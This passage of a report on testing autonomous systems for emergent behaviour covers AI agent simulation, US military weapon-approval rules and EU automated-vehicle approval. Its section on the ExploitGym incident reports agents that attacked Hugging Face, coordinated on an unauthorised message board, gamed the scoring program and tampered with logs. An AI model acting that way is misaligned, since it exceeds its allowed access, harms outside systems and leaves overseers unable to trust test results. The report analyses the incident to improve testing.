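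Agents that use many tools need a fuller simulation. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools used in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of each session, a record of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is impressive, but a convincing tool reply can still be wrong.

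Researchers outside the company don't have its private records. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations instead, their predictions of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

### What 1,200 agents did together

In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test was not isolated from real systems, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

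*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. The agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

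noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 each on average, and that 700 took part in the attack. This was emergent behaviour on a scale that earlier agent tests had barely touched. The agents built on one another's discoveries, so studying any one of them alone would have missed most of it.

The investigators inferred from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. This inference is plausible but uncertain, partly because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed and therefore unreliable. The hide-and-seek agents had also exploited their simulator to score points, but they couldn't discuss it with hundreds of other agents.

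The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI. According to the report's opening, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions apart from removals noted in the text. We also can't tell from one incident how many agents it takes for such cooperation to begin. Finding out would require varying the group size, as swarm researchers do, in a properly isolated environment.

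### What carries over from robot testing

Much of the robotics method works for software agents. Developers can replace simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, as Anthropic did with its customers. They can repeat runs, vary the number of agents, save failures as regression scenarios and check their predictions after release. Some of this is simpler than with robots, because software is easy to copy and companies have records of millions of real conversations.

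Simulating people takes more care. If the same language model plays both the agent and its customers, both may overlook the same trick. Testers can use several models, but results from the shops suggest that they also need real people who are trying to get something out of the agent.

Robot testers can usually assume that the machine doesn't know it is being tested, can't change its own score and can't leave the test track. A capable software agent may violate all three assumptions. Testers therefore need to measure how often the agent recognises their tests, and keep the scoring program and logs where it can't reach them. They also need to secure the test environment before the first run because, unlike a robot in a simulator, an agent connected to real systems can affect them during a test.

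## What must be shown before a system may be fielded?

Nobody can prove that a complicated autonomous system has no undiscovered dangerous emergent behaviour, so whoever approves it has to decide how much evidence is enough. The US military has separate rules for approving a simulator, testing a system and deciding whether to field it. European and UN rules for automated cars cover similar steps, but people outside the developer's organisation make more of the judgements.

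### Approving the simulator

US military policy, set out in Instruction 5000.61, requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit a simulator before using its results as evidence. Verification checks whether engineers built the simulator as specified. Validation checks whether it is accurate enough for a particular purpose. Accreditation is official approval to use it for that purpose.

A simulator can pass all three and still be wrong for another use. In the earlier example, late messages made a group of 16 robots unstable but not a group of 15. A simulator that omits message delay correctly predicts whether groups of up to 15 pass or fail, so an official could reasonably accredit it for those sizes. But if the official accredited it for "testing the swarm", testers could use it for 16 robots and get a wrong result. The stated purpose therefore has to include the number of machines and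 the conditions they will meet.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends, but does not require, methods for these steps, such as spreading simulated runs evenly across the possible conditions and comparing them statistically with physical results. It also notes that operational testers commonly use simulation when a live test would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive. In those cases, they have the fewest physical results for checking the simulator.

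Accrediting the simulator does not approve the weapon. The Department of Defense still listed Instruction 5000.61 as current policy in September 2025.

### Approving an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing of the weapon itself, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt to it, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or request more input from its operator.

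Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. There is usually no finished weapon to test at the first review, so reviewers can't have most of the evidence about emergent behaviour until the second, after the Department has spent much of the money.

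Several kinds of weapon don't need these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and some that defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Programmes must still test these weapons and document why an exemption applies. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to the Army's driverless supply trucks or to AI agents that attack computer networks.

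A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. It isn't always obvious in advance which changes are substantial. For example, the update that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses did not change the rule about buses. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring tests of any change made after the first operational tests, whether or not the change leads to a new review. Programmes must also monitor the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more testing.

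The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than the account a Defense Department official gave in June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Because the directive allows weapons that choose and attack targets after someone has activated them, testers can't assume that a person will be there to stop an unexpected interaction between two such weapons.

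The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set any. Outsiders can't easily infer a threshold from past decisions either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so.

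### A testing manual with a large exclusion

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued in December 2024, gives more detailed instructions on operational testing with the intended users and on live fire testing, which examines how well weapons destroy targets and survive attack.

The manual requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour, which means finding out what form it takes and when it occurs. They must also record any they see so that later tests can account for it. The definition covers unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions between simple components "within a complex AI system". This fits a clash between two programs in one drone better than a collision between two companies' boats, although other parts of the manual require tests of how the AI works with the rest of the system and with its users.

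Several of the manual's other rules would help testers find such behaviour. Testers must have test data that the developer has never seen, including examples unlike the training data. They must consider what happens when engineers compress a neural network to fit the machine's own computer, a problem carmakers also reported. They must combine real equipment with simulation to explore failures safely, and the simulation must go through the three steps above. The programme must also have a plan for deciding when to retest after fielding.

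But the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Department says it will extend the manual to them when methods for testing them mature. The exclusion covers many of the systems most likely to surprise their makers. Reinforcement learning produced the box-riding hide-and-seek agents, and at least one team in the AlphaDogfight contest used it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face run on generative AI.

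The requirement to characterise emergent behaviour also refers to a system that "learns and changes its behavior" as it takes in data. The rest of the manual covers such systems in little detail because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, usually in training that ends before fielding.

Despite the exclusion, the directive still requires testing for a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, though its testers have less guidance. There is no clear sign that the Department has withdrawn or replaced the manual, but the office that wrote it has since shrunk.

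### Changes in 2025 and 2026

That office belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on major weapons independently of the people developing them. Under the Department of Defense directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number, and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did.

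On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods will be reviewed internally before any publication, and some may be classified.

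The updated directive was due by 3 September. The Department does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force. Congress may add its own requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step in the Senate.

The Department has changed how it approves some weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on defences against drones. Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Each service must use existing test results from the other services, and officials must grant interim approval when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy'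 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November.

Reusing test results saves time when the system and its surroundings are the same, but emergent behaviour can make a system dangerous even when the system itself hasn't changed. Suppose a drone defence system passes one service's tests alone, and another service installs four identical units around an airfield. Two units may now fire at the same drone while another drone gets through, or one unit may mistake another's interceptor for an attack. Approvers should treat a change in the number of systems, or in what operates near them, as a material change.

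On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review reports that the project behind it will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project aims to have the command working by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders say that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

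ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new military software policy that connects operational evaluation with the automated systems that build and deliver each release. If those systems rerun a library of past failures for every release, they could catch faults like the one with the school buses before the software goes out. They would catch few of the failures that appear only with real radios, weather or people.

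### The case for speed and the case for independent testing

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". There is a serious argument for fielding systems quickly. Troops without a defence are in danger while officials deliberate, and an enemy who changes tactics every few months can make a two-year test programme obsolete. Early use also produces evidence about real surroundings and users that no simulator can supply.

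The risk of delaying a system can be compared with the risk of fielding it with an undiscovered fault. Suppose 20 bases each suffer one damaging drone attack a year, and a new defence would stop half of them. A six-month delay would then allow about five attacks that the defence would have stopped. Suppose six months of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause 20 friendly-fire incidents. Testing then prevents two incidents on average, so if an attack and a friendly-fire incident are equally harmful, it is better to field the system now. If the chance of finding the fault is 50%, testing prevents ten incidents on average and the delay is worth it.

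Officials can estimate the attacks fairly well from experience, but they have almost no basis for choosing between 10% and 50%. Officials told to weigh both risks may therefore favour speed, because the harm from delay is much easier to see.

Independent testing can reveal more of the hidden risk. A development team usually builds its simulator on the same assumptions as its machine, so it is likely to overlook the same things in both. Outsiders might notice them, but in the Air Combat Evolution programme they can't check how closely simulation matched flight. A development team also has deadlines to meet, which gives it a conflict of interest. A command that buys autonomous weapons, fields them and runs its own operational tests would have a similar conflict, unless its testers could report a failure without going through the people responsible for the schedule.

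US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter a week after the presidential memorandum that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict US bases or flights. An adversary would have a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Ordinary accident statistics would understate this risk, because the adversary would be looking for ways to make the weapon fail.

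The case for fielding systems quickly depends on monitoring them afterwards, because a team that approves a system early without monitoring it loses the main benefit of early approval. That monitoring may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The group that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

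Fielding a system quickly is easiest to justify when it closely resembles one that has already passed, an operator can stop it, and only a few units enter service at first. But a small deployment can't reveal behaviour that emerges only when many units operate together. An interim approval should therefore limit how many units operate together, and officials should raise the limit in steps as results come in.

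### Automated cars in Europe

A carmaker in the European Union needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a type of fully automated vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what the authority examines. It allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulators, models and data they used, which it calls the virtual toolchain, are credible.

The assessment considers five properties:

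| Property | What the assessor wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the toolchain simulate, and where does it stop? | It models rain but not flooded roads |
| Accuracy | How closely do its results match physical measurements? | Simulated stopping distances are within half a metre of those on the track |
| Correctness | Are its data and calculations sound? | Halving the time step doesn't change the result |
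| Usability | Do the people running it have the right training? | Staff can recognise a sensor model used outside its limits |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this driving system and the places it will operate? | A motorway simulator is the wrong tool for a city taxi |

The manufacturer also has to explain who controls changes to the toolchain, where its data came from and what assumptions it relies on. The manufacturer tests how sensitive the results are to uncertain settings, then compares simulated runs with physical ones. The authority and its technical service, an approved test organisation, examine this evidence and can run their own tests to check it. These steps correspond to verification, validation and accreditation in the American system, but here people outside the organisation seeking approval make the final judgement.

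Simulation is only one part of the evidence. UN guidance, known as the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving, combines it with four others, and the EU regulation takes a similar approach. They fit together roughly as follows:

1. An audit examines how the manufacturer looks for hazards, designs against them and manages safety.
2. Simulation covers a large number of scenarios, including dangerous ones.
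3. Track tests repeat some of them with a real car, which also checks the simulator.
4. Tests on public roads expose the car to traffic that nobody scripted.
5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors cars in service and reports serious problems, which become new scenarios.

The San Francisco power cut shows why one kind of evidence can't replace another. The cars would have done well in a track test with a dark traffic light and on a drive through the city on a normal day. An auditor who asked what all the cars depend on might have identified the remote staff as a weak point. A simulation could then have shown how many simultaneous requests the staff could handle. Reports from smaller power cuts might have given some warning if they had included waiting times as well as crashes.

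The UN guidance isn't law. WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a binding regulation for automated driving. Anyone relying on that regulation will need to check whether it passed and which countries apply it, because such regulations bind only the countries that choose to apply them. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement under which they are made.

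### How the rules compare

| Rules | Evidence about emergent behaviour | Who judges it | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.61 | Evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for its purpose, which may include predicting emergence | The official who accredits the simulator | Depends on the purpose |
| Directive 3000.09 | Analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour in realistic tests | Senior defence officials, unless the weapon is exempt | None in the directive |
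| Manual 5000.101 | A description and record of emergent behaviour, but no procedures for reinforcement learning or generative AI | Military test organisations | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Mainly indirect, through hazard analysis, scenarios and tests | A national approval authority | An indicative 1 death per 10 million hours |
| UN guidance | Mainly indirect, as in the EU | Authorities that choose to use it | None |

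The American rules are more explicit about emergent behaviour. The European rules give outsiders a stronger role and come closest to setting a numerical safety target. The EU figure is a suggestion, based on accident data for existing vehicles, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show it leads to comparable safety.

The EU figure is stricter than Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for American roads, which is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. By their method, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that a car meets the EU figure, or 34 years with a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock. Before approval, manufacturers therefore have to support a claim to meet the figure mainly with simulation, track tests and argument.

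A limit on deaths also does little to control many emergent failures, such as the blocked streets in the San Francisco power cut. An authority could set separate limits for these, for example on how many cars may be stopped in traffic at once and how long the operator may take to clear them.
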